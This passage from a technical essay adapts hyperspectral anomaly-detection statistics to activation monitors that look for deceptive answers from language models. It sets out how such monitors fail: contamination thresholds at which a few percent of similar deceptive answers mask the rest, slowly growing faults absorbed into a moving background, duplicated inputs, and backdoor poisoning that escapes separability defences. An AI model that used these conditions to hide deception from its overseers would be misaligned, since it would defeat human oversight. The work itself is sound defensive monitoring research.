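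A matched filter or linear probe uses only one direction, so heavy tails affect it less. With ν = 10, a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms gives 1.3 per cent. The error is larger at stricter settings, where a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 10,000 gives about one in 1,000.

### What hyperspectral researchers measured

Manolakis and colleagues interpret the Gaussian vector z as natural variation in a material's spectrum and α as conditions such as illumination. They divided an image from the HYDICE airborne sensor into eight blocks and also selected areas of trees, grass, and mixed road and grass. The Mahalanobis scores had heavier tails than Gaussian data would produce, and t distributions were a more promising fit. An earlier paper, *Statistics of hyperspectral imaging data* (Manolakis, Marden and colleagues, 2001), also found heavy tails in the output of the matched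 filter.

Acito, Corsini and Diani (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of Hyper-Spectral Data*, measured how non-Gaussian backgrounds affect false alarms. They took 369,951 pixels of grass and 23,482 of bare soil from an Italian scene, with 52 bands per pixel, and applied the RX detector to each class. They chose thresholds that about one pixel in a thousand exceeded, then compared this rate with the rates several models predicted.

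| | Grass | Bare soil |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 168.6 | 129.2 |
| Observed false-alarm rate | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Gaussian prediction | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| t distribution that fits typical scores | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| t distribution that fits the tail | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The Gaussian prediction for grass is too low by a factor of about 30 billion. An operator would more likely go wrong by using the chi-squared distribution to set the threshold. For one false alarm in a thousand with 52 bands, that threshold is about 89. Under the two t distributions for grass, between 2 and 5 per cent of ordinary pixels would exceed it.

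The results in the last row look better than they are because Acito and colleagues fitted those distributions to the same scores they then predicted. No single t distribution matched both the typical scores and the tail. The tails were heavy even though each class contained only one kind of ground cover, so dividing a background into similar groups does not by itself remove them.

### When a better model changes the ranking

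A heavy-tailed model does not necessarily improve detection. Under any elliptically contoured distribution, a point becomes less probable as its Mahalanobis distance grows. So if anomalies could be anywhere, the RX ranking is still the best one, and the AUROC stays the same. Adler-Golden (2009) points out in *Improved Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection in Heavy-Tailed Backgrounds* that such a model changes only the threshold for a given false-alarm rate.

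An operator who knows the target direction b can do more. The normalised matched filter, also called the adaptive cosine estimator, is

(bᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))² / [(bᵀΣ⁻¹b) · (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)]

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the pixel and the target after whitening. Doubling α multiplies the top and bottom by four, so α cancels. In Manolakis and colleagues' tests on three targets in a forest scene, this detector typically did better than the ordinary matched filter and RX. It still gave more false alarms at high thresholds than Gaussian theory predicted, which suggests the background was not exactly elliptical either. An activation monitor could apply the same formula to a probe by dividing the probe's output by the activation's whitened length. RX has no equivalent, because dividing each whitened deviation by its own length would give every point the same score.

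A heavy-tailed model can also change the ranking when a detector compares two measurements. Theiler and Scovel looked for changes between two images of the same scene. The Gaussian method takes the Mahalanobis score of the pair of pixels and subtracts the two separate scores. One of their heavy-tailed methods divides instead:

(score of the pair + ν − 2) / (sum of the separate scores + ν − 2)

A pixel that is extreme in both images raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it is less likely to look like a change. The heavy-tailed methods did better than the Gaussian one on a real pair of images, in which the change was two tarps placed on a grassy field, and in four simulations of changes in an AVIRIS image. A monitor that compares activations before and after a model update could use the same ratio.

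### Tails that differ between directions

Adler-Golden found that a background can depart from the elliptical model in a way that affects the RX ranking. In a 52-band image of suburban Indiana, the principal components with the most variance had heavy tails, while those with the least were mostly sensor noise and closer to Gaussian. Whitening gives all components the same variance but leaves these differences in shape. RX therefore gives a value six standard deviations from the mean the same score in every component, even though such values are more common in the heavy-tailed ones.

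Adler-Golden's corrected score gives each whitened component xᵢ its own exponent:

score = Σᵢ (aᵢ|xᵢ|)^Pᵢ

If every exponent is 2 and all the aᵢ are equal, this ranks pixels as RX does. A smaller exponent allows for heavier tails. To fit the exponent and aᵢ for each component, the program makes a histogram of that component. It tries exponents from 0.1 to 2.0, uses linear regression to find the best aᵢ for each exponent, and keeps the pair that best fits the logarithm of the counts.

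Suppose one component is Gaussian and another follows a double exponential distribution, for which P = 1, and both have a variance of 1. An ordinary pixel deviates by at least six standard deviations about once in 500 million times in the Gaussian component and once in 4,800 times in the double exponential component. RX adds 36 to the score for a six-standard-deviation value in either component. The corrected score adds 18 for the Gaussian component and 8.5 for the double exponential component, the same amount it would add for a Gaussian deviation of 4.1 standard deviations.

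On the Indiana image, the corrected score reduced false detections by a factor of ten to a hundred when the targets were three green tarps, and by a factor of ten or more when they were 12 pixels from residential areas. On farmland near Davis, California, the reduction was at most twofold, because the correction relies on systematic variation in tail heaviness across components, and there was less of it there. Adler-Golden warns that the score may do worse than RX when the background is elliptical but heavy-tailed.

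An older remedy is to leave out the leading components, which helped in Indiana but hurt slightly in Davis. Bolluyt and Comaniciu found the opposite useful for image models, keeping only the leading components. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, show that the right choice depends on the model. Detecting unfamiliar images took only a few leading components in some image models and most of them in others, while one model did best with mainly the low-variance components. Adler-Golden's score avoids an all-or-nothing choice, and an operator could fit it to activations using only trusted examples.

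### Activations that vary too much in length

The α in the elliptical model is close to the length of an activation vector, which can be measured directly. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied this length in 44 image classifiers. They took the activations just before the final classification step, fitted a mean for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one shared covariance matrix, and scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean.

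In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors should all have nearly the same length. For example, with a mean of zero and equal variance in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would vary by only about 2 per cent. Müller and Hein fitted Gaussians to the activations of the model SwinV2-B, then drew simulated activations from those Gaussians. The simulated activations varied little in length, but the real ones varied far more, both between classes and within them.

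Because of these differences, long activations got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. The detector caught every unfamiliar activation when Müller and Hein doubled the activations' length, and missed every one when they halved it. Even a vector of zeros passed as ordinary. The covariance matrix had probably included the variation in length, so the origin no longer counted as far from ordinary activations. This could also explain why such detectors often miss plain black images, which tend to produce short activations.

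Their remedy is to divide every activation by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the scores. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images missed when the threshold allows 5 per cent false alarms, averaged over five test sets. (Müller and Hein call this the false-positive rate, because they count familiar images as the positives.)

| Model | Original length | Unit length |
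|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 27.8 | 18.8 |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L16, "augreg" training | 21.0 | 23.9 |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 models. The contrastive ResNet50, an extreme case, accounts for only about one point of the 7.6-point average gain. The models were also tested on 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, where a model fails a test if it misses at least 10 per cent of the images. SwinV2-B failed ten of these tests and a CLIP model failed 14 before normalisation, and neither failed any afterwards.

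The exceptions fit the explanation fairly well. In the "augreg" model that Müller and Hein examined most closely, lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts and did not correlate with the scores. Normalisation therefore had little to correct and could only remove information.

### What length can tell a monitor

In the grassland example, a pixel with readings of (10, 20) has the same colour as average grass but half the brightness. Its RX score is 20, which is very unusual. The pixel points in the same direction as the average pixel, so after normalisation it scores less than 1. This removes a false alarm if the pixel is grass in shadow, but hides the target if it is a dark vehicle painted to match the colour of grass.

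For the standard ResNet50, normalisation reduced the share of missed images from 75.5 to 65.4 per cent on the two test sets most similar to ImageNet, but raised it from 32.2 to 43.0 per cent on the three less similar sets. Vector length seems to have made very different images easier to detect in this model, but subtler differences harder to detect.

An operator can also keep some of the variation in length. Janiak and colleagues divide each activation by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and β = 1 gives them all unit length. At β = 0.5, a vector four times as long as another ends up twice as long. The best β varied between models and datasets. Their method for choosing β needs only ordinary data, and the chosen value often did better than either 0 or 1.

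### A few enormous numbers in language models

Language models have a more extreme version of this problem. At a few tokens, often including the first, a handful of coordinates take values far larger than all the others, called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a common definition of them as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions and hardly change with the input. Setting them to zero badly damages the model, but replacing them with their averages does little harm, so they seem to work as built-in constants.

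The size of the largest activation values varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers with very large values, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds of components.

These values distort a Mahalanobis monitor less than they distort straight-line distance, because whitening divides by the variance they create. But they can still hide other deviations in the same coordinate. Suppose a coordinate normally has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but 1 per cent of tokens have a value of 1,000. The mean becomes 10 and the variance about 9,900. On this coordinate alone, a token at 1,000 scores 99, while a token at 100 scores only 0.8, even though it is 100 standard deviations from the normal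 mean.

Massive activations can also undermine several remedies discussed so far:

- **Unit length.** If 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a value of 1,000, the vector is about 16 times as long as it would be without that value. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the vector to a sixteenth of its usual size.
- **Averaging over tokens.** One value of 1,000 adds 50 to the average of a 20-token answer but only 2 to that of a 500-token answer, so short answers may look anomalous.
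- **Shrinkage.** If one component holds 90 per cent of the variance, shrinking towards the average variance with a strength of 0.1 would roughly double the typical variance in the other directions.

The operator should therefore deal with massive activations before applying these methods, which may be fairly easy because they are so regular. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once they appear, the affected token's activation keeps nearly the same length and direction across the middle layers and across inputs. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them in six models to a single input channel of one layer. The operator could use clean data to list the affected tokens and dimensions, then leave those tokens out or model their background separately. Deleting only the dimensions would be riskier because other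 tokens may carry useful information in them.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that may avoid much of the problem. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's and divides each coordinate of the difference by its usual standard deviation. Values that stay constant between layers should cancel, except at the layers where they first appear or fade. But the monitor ignores correlations between coordinates within a layer, so it would miss an anomaly like pixel B in the grassland example, which is unusual only in how its two bands combine.

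No one appears to have repeated Acito and colleagues' comparison on a large language model, so we don't know how heavy the tails of its Mahalanobis scores are. The scores can still be useful. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guardrail model with a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how surprising the text was. On average, the combination caught 7 percentage points more of the alignment failures than the guardrail model alone.

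### Changing the score or moving the threshold

Setting the threshold on held-out ordinary examples is the simplest precaution against errors in the covariance matrix, and it also corrects the false-alarm rate for heavy tails. With enough examples, it works for any distribution, as long as future ordinary cases resemble the held-out ones.

Heavy tails still cause missed detections after the threshold is corrected, because moving the threshold cannot improve the ranking. For the two-dimensional t distribution with ν = 10, the threshold for one false alarm in a thousand is 23.8, compared with 13.8 for a Gaussian, so a point at the threshold is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean instead of 3.7. The effect is larger in 4,096 dimensions. With ν = 100, the threshold for 1 per cent false alarms is about 5,750, compared with 4,310 for a Gaussian. An activation that would otherwise have an average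 score must be shifted by about 41 standard deviations to reach it, compared with 15 for a Gaussian background.

A threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate on average can also flag some kinds of input more often than others. When Müller and Hein allowed 5 per cent false alarms with the original lengths, the flagged images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Normalisation raised this to 728. If every image were equally likely to be flagged, the number would be about 920, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. A language-model monitor with an acceptable overall rate could likewise flag most requests in one language.

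Changing the score can improve both the ranking and the spread of false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) improves on Mahalanobis++ by also measuring how much an image's distances to the different class means vary. An ordinary image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary more than those of an unfamiliar image. The paper still describes setting the threshold from ordinary validation images instead of a chi-squared table. The operator should choose the score before setting the threshold, because changing the score later, even just by using a different β, makes the old threshold invalid.

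## Keeping targets out of the background statistics

The corrections for small samples and heavy tails assume that the background data contain no targets, which an operator can seldom be sure of. An analyst usually estimates the covariance matrix from the same image that may contain the hidden vehicle, and a company's log of ordinary answers may include some of the deceptive ones it wants to find. Such targets increase the estimated variance in their own direction, which lowers the score of every similar target, an effect statisticians call masking.

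### How a few targets can hide the rest

Suppose a fraction p of the background data are targets, all shifted from the background mean by the same vector δ. Let s = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is what the shift would add to a target's average score if the background were clean. If the operator knows the mean but estimates the covariance matrix from the contaminated data, the estimate approaches

Σ + pδδᵀ

After whitening with the true Σ, the extra term multiplies the variance along the target direction by 1 + ps and leaves the other directions alone. The shift then adds only

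(1 − p)s / (1 + ps)

to a target's average RX score. This is close to s for faint targets, but it levels off at (1 − p)/p as s grows. With 1 per cent contamination, a target gains at most 99 points, however extreme it is.

The ceiling exists because whitening makes the average squared deviation equal to 1 in every direction. If one case in 100 is a target, and the targets account for all the variation in their direction, each has a squared deviation of 100 there. An ordinary case in clean data would average 1, so the gain is 99.

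If the operator flags scores more than 3 standard deviations above the background mean, a target in 4,096 dimensions must gain 272 points to be flagged. The maximum gain falls below this once contamination exceeds about 0.37 per cent, and most targets then escape detection, however strong they are. In 200 dimensions, a target needs only 60 points, and the contamination limit is about 1.6 per cent. We calculated these figures ourselves, assuming a Gaussian background. Estimating the mean from the same data lowers the maximum gain to (1 − 2p)/p, where p is the contaminated fraction, but this hardly changes either limit.

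The table shows how far from the background mean a target must be, in standard deviations, for its average score to reach the threshold.

| Targets in the background data | 200 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.3% | 8.6 | 38.6 |
| 0.5% | 9.3 | impossible |
| 1% | 12.4 | impossible |
| 1.5% | 26.6 | impossible |
| 2% | impossible | impossible |

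So 40 deceptive answers of the same kind in a background of 10,000 are enough to hide that kind of deception from an RX detector on one layer of a small language model. Loosening the threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms raises the contamination limit only slightly, to about 0.46 per cent. Contamination also worsens the ranking. At 1 per cent contamination in 4,096 dimensions, even an infinitely strong target has an AUROC of only about 0.78.

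The limit applies to each direction separately. If the deceptive answers in a log are split equally among ten unrelated kinds, together they can make up about 3.7 per cent of the log before any one kind reaches the limit.

### Why a matched filter can survive contamination

Theiler and Foy (2006), in *Effect of signal contamination in matched-filter detection of the signal*, showed that the same contamination may do a matched filter no harm at all. Suppose the strength of a gas plume varies across a scene with variance v, and is uncorrelated with the ground beneath it. The contaminated covariance matrix is Σ + vbbᵀ, where b is the plume's signature, so the filter q that the operator computes satisfies

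(Σ + vbbᵀ)q = b

Since bᵀq is a single number, the term vb(bᵀq) is a multiple of b. Moving it to the right-hand side leaves Σq equal to a multiple of b, so q is proportional to Σ⁻¹b, the clean filter. Contamination therefore rescales the output by the same factor for targets and ordinary cases. This is not true of RX, which adds the shrunken contribution from the target direction to contributions from thousands of directions that have not shrunk.

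The result also applies to a difference-of-means probe. If a fraction p of the examples labelled honest are deceptive in the same way as those labelled deceptive, the measured difference shortens from δ to (1 − p)δ but keeps its direction.

In practice, some correlation between the plume and the ground remains. A plume covers one part of a scene, and the ground there differs a little from the ground elsewhere, so the contaminated covariance matrix mixes that difference with the plume's signature. Theiler and Foy simulated a large plume of nitrogen dioxide over a piece of an AVIRIS image, with a fainter plume in one corner. Contamination cut the filter's signal-to-clutter ratio by a factor of 12, and the faint plume could not be distinguished from variations in the ground. When they shuffled the pixels before adding the plumes, so that the gas lay over a random sample of the ground, the loss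 dropped to about 30 per cent.

Deceptive answers could be correlated with their background in the same way, for instance if most of them came from coding tasks. Suppose the target lies 5 standard deviations out, and the tasks where it occurs differ from the rest by 2 standard deviations in some unrelated direction. By Theiler and Foy's formula, the filter would lose about 1 per cent of its signal-to-clutter ratio at 1 per cent contamination, and 45 per cent at 10 per cent. A level of contamination that stops RX from detecting targets in 4,096 dimensions would hardly affect a good probe.

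The change of scale matters if the operator takes the threshold from theory. In *Convergence Performance of Adaptive Detectors, Part 3*, Gerlach (1992) analysed two radar detectors whose thresholds depend on the estimated covariance matrix, with a target-like signal in one of the background samples. As that signal grew stronger, both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate fell. A low number of alarms is therefore not evidence that the background is clean. Gerlach also warned against relying on more data to solve the problem, because extra samples dilute a single contaminated one but may include others.

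### When stronger targets are harder to see

A matched filter is protected from contamination only if b is the target's true direction. Theiler, Foy and Fraser (2006), in *Nonlinear signal contamination effects for gaseous plume detection in hyperspectral imagery*, examined gas plumes that don't meet this condition. Light passing through a gas decreases exponentially with the amount of gas. In a dense plume, little light remains at the wavelengths the gas absorbs best, so adding gas mainly affects the other wavelengths, and the spectrum no longer matches the signature of a thin plume.

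In the simulations, the signal-to-clutter ratio fell as the plume's density increased beyond a certain point. The effect on the image was subtle when the covariance matrix was clean, but dramatic when it was contaminated. With a contaminated matrix, the filter detected only the wispy edges of an extremely dense plume and missed the centre. Adjusting the signature to the expected density helped, much more so when the matrix was contaminated.

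Contamination magnifies the error because the filter treats the true target direction as a major source of clutter and suppresses it. A probe's direction is always an estimate, so the same could happen with activations. Suppose a probe has a whitened cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true direction, and the operator whitens it with a background that contains 1 per cent targets. Our own calculation gives the target's average output, in standard deviations of the output for ordinary cases:

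| Target's distance from the mean | Output, clean background | Output, contaminated background |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 45 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 90 | 2.0 |

When the background statistics include the target, a faint target is only slightly harder to detect, but a very strong one becomes harder to detect than a faint one. An operator who suspects heavy contamination may do better to whiten less or to use the probe without whitening.

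### Removing suspects and refitting

One remedy is to run the detector, remove the cases it flags, estimate the background again, and repeat until the flagged set stops changing. This works well when contamination is below the limit. Suppose 0.3 per cent of a large background in 4,096 dimensions consists of extremely strong targets. With the threshold at 3 standard deviations, the first pass catches about three quarters of them. Removing these raises the ceiling from 332 to more than 1,300, and the second pass catches nearly all the rest.

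With 1 per cent contamination, the first pass catches only about 3 per cent of the targets. Removing so few hardly raises the ceiling, so the procedure stalls with about 97 per cent of the targets still in the background.

*BACON* (Billor, Velleman and Hadi, 2000) works outward from the centre instead. It starts with a small set of the points that have the lowest Mahalanobis distances, typically four or five points per dimension. It computes the mean and covariance of this set, uses them to measure the distance of every point in the data, and forms a new set from all the points below a threshold. It repeats these steps until the set stops growing.

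Starting from the centre makes the method more resistant to masking. Suppose the example with 1 per cent contamination has 100,000 answers, and the program starts with the 16,384 that score lowest. Even masked targets score somewhat above average, so only about 0.11 per cent of the starting set are targets. That is below the limit, and the next step can exclude the remaining targets. With 5 per cent contamination, however, targets make up about 3.6 per cent of the starting set, and the program adds most of the remaining targets as the set grows.

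Repeated cases are a much worse problem than the targets considered so far, which each had their own random variation in addition to the shared shift. If a fraction p of the background consists of exact copies of one answer, that answer's total score is at most 1/p. Copies that make up 1 per cent of the data score at most 100, whereas ordinary answers in 4,096 dimensions average about 4,096, so BACON would begin with the copies. Even an answer that makes up 0.03 per cent of the log would score below average, however strange it was. An operator should therefore remove duplicates and near-duplicates before computing anything, especially if an attacker can send the same prompt many times.

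### The minimum covariance determinant

Another approach estimates the covariance from the most compact part of the data. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method finds the h points, out of N, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and uses that matrix as the estimate. The determinant is the product of the variances along the principal axes of the data cloud, so a small determinant means a small ellipsoid. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) explains that h is at least half of N and that the method can tolerate outliers in up to about half of the data. The last step rescales the matrix, because a compact subset understates the spread of the whole.

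Trying every subset would take far too long. Grosklos and Theiler (2015), in *Ellipsoids for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, describe the usual shortcut:

1. Draw d + 1 points at random, just enough to give an invertible covariance matrix in d dimensions.
2. Compute their mean and covariance, and use these to score all N points.
3. Keep the h points with the lowest scores, and compute a new mean and covariance from them.
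4. Repeat the scoring and selection until the determinant stops falling. A theorem guarantees that it never rises.
5. Start again from other random draws, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

The random draw in the first step is less likely to be free of targets in higher dimensions. With 1 per cent contamination, a draw of 201 points in 200 dimensions contains no targets about 13 per cent of the time, so a few dozen draws will almost certainly include some clean ones. In 4,096 dimensions the probability is about one in 10¹⁸. The later steps can sometimes recover from a contaminated start, but they are not guaranteed to. The subset must also contain more points than dimensions for its covariance matrix to be invertible, and several times more for the inverse to be usable. Matteoli, Diani and Corsini (2009), in *Improved covariance matrix estimation*, observe that researchers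 have typically studied contamination and small samples separately.

The MCD can also select the wrong points. A cluster of near-identical targets has almost no spread, so including it lowers the variance in every direction except the one that leads to the cluster. If such a cluster makes up 1 per cent of the subset in 200 dimensions, including it lowers the determinant unless it is more than about 25 standard deviations away. In 4,096 dimensions, that threshold rises to billions of standard deviations. Targets that vary as much as ordinary cases do not have this effect.

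Robustness may also be the wrong priority. Grosklos and Theiler compared the MCD with the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the data, which depends almost entirely on the most extreme points. They judged each method by the volume it needed to enclose nearly all the pixels in a real image. On the images they tested, fitting the outer edge of the background mattered more than resisting outliers. Real backgrounds have heavy tails, so a method that discards extreme points may discard rare but ordinary ones. The result depends on the data containing few true anomalies, which an operator has to know from some other source.

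### Splitting the data into a simple part and a rare part

Low-rank plus sparse decomposition starts from the idea that a scene contains only a few materials, so combinations of a few spectra should account for nearly every ordinary pixel. The analyst puts the pixels side by side as the columns of a matrix X and looks for a split

X = L + S

where the columns of L vary in only a few directions and most columns of S are zero. A typical program alternates between two steps. It approximates X − S by its leading components to get L, then moves the columns that L explains worst into S. The analyst can then compute the background mean and covariance from L and score the original pixels with the Mahalanobis distance.

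This helps when anomalies are rare and unlike one another. But a thousand targets that share a shift add only one direction to L, which may increase the program's objective less than a thousand non-zero columns in S would. If there are enough of these targets, they will be absorbed into L like another background material.

Chang and Ghamisi (2022), in *Nonnegative-Constrained Joint Collaborative Representation with Union Dictionary for Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, try to avoid contamination by modelling both the background and the anomalies. They divide the image into small uniform regions and use the pixels in the densest part of each region's data as background examples. They use the pixels with the highest RX scores as anomaly examples. A large group of similar targets could make both selections fail, because the targets would form a dense cluster and lower their own RX scores.

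### SPECTRE and the search for poisoned training data

A large group of similar targets increases the variance in one direction. RX does not use this increase to detect them, but someone who knows how much the clean data vary in each direction can look for the excess.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) used this idea to find poisoned training images. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker might add pictures of trucks to the training data, each with one altered pixel and the label "deer". The classifier learns to answer "deer" whenever that pixel appears. The paper's method trains a model on the suspect data, finds the direction in which the activations for each label vary most, removes the images furthest out in that direction, and retrains the model.

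The direction of greatest variance often reflects natural variation among deer rather than the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the poison usually lay in directions where clean images varied little, so whitening should reveal it. Because the poison distorts the ordinary covariance matrix, they whitened with a robust estimate that approximates the covariance of the clean images alone. The number of samples this estimate needs grows with the square of the dimension, and they had only 5,000 clean images per label in 4,096 dimensions. They therefore first reduced the activations to at most about 100 principal components, choosing the number automatically.

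After robust whitening, clean images have a variance of about 1 in every direction, and any direction with a larger variance is suspicious. SPECTRE gives each whitened activation h a quantum entropy score:

score = hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I)/(‖C‖ − 1))

Here C is the covariance matrix of all the whitened data, including the poison, ‖C‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The name comes from a quantum version of entropy in the optimisation problem that Q solves. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the Mahalanobis score divided by the number of dimensions. With α very large, only the direction of greatest variance counts. As a compromise, Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, which gives that direction about 55 times (e⁴) the weight of a direction with a variance of 1. When 500 poisoned images shared one trigger, the poison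 spread over several directions. A score based only on the direction of greatest variance missed 118 of these images, while the score with α = 4 missed none. Equal weights did worse when the attacker used fewer images and divided them among several triggers, because the weaker signal was confined to fewer directions.

The next table shows how many poisoned images they found in several attacks. In each case they removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added, which assumes the defender knows roughly how many were added.

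| Attack | Poisoned images | Found without whitening | Found with ordinary whitening | Found with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One altered pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three groups, a different pixel in each | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two groups, a different wave pattern in each | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Correctly labelled images, slightly distorted | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

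Stopping most of these attacks required robust estimation, though ordinary whitening was enough for the last. When 125 images were poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked 63 per cent of the time without a defence. The 2018 method raised this to 83 per cent because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks in which the activations of poisoned and clean images no longer separate clearly, and defences that rely on this separation did poorly. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) gave the first theoretical justification for SPECTRE's approach. They also compared defences for a shared model that keeps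 training on data held by many users, up to 3 per cent of them malicious in each round. SPECTRE delayed the backdoor longest, but every defence let a little poison through in each round, and within 12,000 rounds the backdoor worked almost every time against all of them.

To fix this, they trained a second model from scratch on filtered data and stopped early, before it could learn the backdoor. They use the main model for most inputs and switch to the second whenever the main model gives the answer the attacker wants. On handwritten characters, this cut the attacks' success rate by 95 to 99 per cent.

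SPECTRE's score suits an operator who has a large batch of data and suspects it contains many similar targets. It is less useful for detecting a single strange answer, because one answer adds almost nothing to the batch's variance. Johnston and colleagues later tried the score on their "quirky" language models.

### How clean a trusted set can be

Many monitors avoid the problem by assuming a trusted set of clean examples. In *DUP*, for example, the user downloads a model from a stranger but has a small trusted set. The monitor uses part of the set to estimate the background and the rest to choose a threshold that rejects 5 per cent of clean inputs. The assumption is reasonable for backdoors, because an attacker who did not write the examples is unlikely to have put the trigger in them.

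It is harder to justify for deception, because the model writes the answers and may reply dishonestly even to an innocent prompt. The operator could use text written by people or by an older model, but the model's activations on such text may differ from those on its own writing, which could cause false alarms.

If reviewers read n answers chosen at random from a set and find no deception, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the set's true rate of deception is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.37 per cent therefore takes about 810 answers, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every deceptive answer. If they recognise only half, they need to read twice as many. Reading more answers can't rule out a kind of lie that the reviewers are unable to recognise.

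A trusted set doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 1 per cent of a log is deceptive in the same way and a filter removes four fifths of those answers. Contamination drops to about 0.2 per cent, and a target in 4,096 dimensions can reach the threshold at a distance of about 24 standard deviations. Without the filter, it could not reach the threshold at any distance. The filter could be a probe, a second language model that reads the text, or both. Filters that make different mistakes are preferable, because the limit depends on how many similar deceptive answers remain.

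The need for data also makes it harder to keep targets out. Two examples per dimension means 8,192 answers, which is a lot for people to read, and 31 deceptive ones among them would exceed the limit. One compromise is to estimate the covariance matrix from a large unread log and check it against a smaller reviewed set. A few hundred reviewed answers are too few to estimate the full matrix, but they can give the variance along any direction chosen in advance to within 5 or 10 per cent. If the unread log varies much more than the reviewed set along a known deception direction, it probably contains targets.

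### When a moving background follows a fault

A background that updates itself, as ERX's does, can gradually absorb a fault. With ERX's default weight of 0.1, the moving mean trails a steady drift by ten updates. Suppose the operator of a language-model monitor updates the background once a day, and a fault moves every answer by 1.6 standard deviations a day in the same direction. Each day's answers are then 16 standard deviations from the moving mean, just short of the 16.5 at which an average answer reaches the threshold in 4,096 dimensions. After a month the answers have moved 48 standard deviations, but the monitor has never flagged more than half of a day's answers. A smaller weight catches slower drifts, but a slow enough drift still goes undetected.

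Leaving flagged answers out of the updates does not keep a slowly growing fault out of the background. If a fault that affects 1 per cent of answers appears overnight at 30 standard deviations, a monitor with a clean background flags practically every case, and none enter the background. If the fault instead grows to that size over several months, the monitor flags only about 3 per cent of the faulty answers when the fault is at 10 standard deviations, and the rest become part of the background. By the time the fault reaches 30 standard deviations, contamination is close to 1 per cent and the ceiling is about 100 points, far below the 272 needed for a flag. The monitor then misses about 97 per cent of the faulty answers indefinitely.

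In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model learned from the poison that the filter missed, so the damage accumulated. A moving average of the background is only partly comparable, because it gradually discounts old data and its contamination cannot exceed the share of targets among recent unflagged answers. In high dimensions, though, even that share may be enough to hide the targets.

The operator can guard against slow faults by also keeping a fixed trusted background and comparing the average of each day's answers with it. This comparison is very sensitive to small shifts. Over 10,000 independent answers in 4,096 dimensions, random variation puts the average at a squared distance of about 0.41 from the true mean, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The slow fault in the example moves the average by 0.3 standard deviations and adds 0.09 to the squared distance, ten times the standard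 deviation of that distance.

Changes in what people ask would also move the average. The operator can separate the two causes by running the same trusted prompts through the model after every update. If the activations on those prompts change, the cause is the model, not its users. This test will reveal a growing fault only if some of the prompts trigger it.

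## Setting a threshold and living with false alarms

An operator with a clean background and a good score still has to decide what score should raise an alarm. Real targets are usually so rare that most alarms are false, even when the false-alarm rate looks low. The threshold therefore determines how much work the monitor creates and whether anyone can keep up with it.

### What a constant false-alarm rate guarantees

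Suppose the operator in the invented grassland example watches a single band and flags any pixel at least 15.5 percentage points above the mean. The standard deviation is 5 points, so about one ordinary pixel in a thousand exceeds the threshold. If a drought makes the grass patchier and the standard deviation doubles, 6 per cent of ordinary pixels will exceed it. A constant false-alarm rate detector divides each pixel's difference from the mean by the current standard deviation, so the rate stays at about one in a thousand.

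This guarantee holds only if the background data come from the same distribution as the pixel under test, contain no targets, and have the shape the theory assumes. Heavy tails, for example, cause extra alarms.

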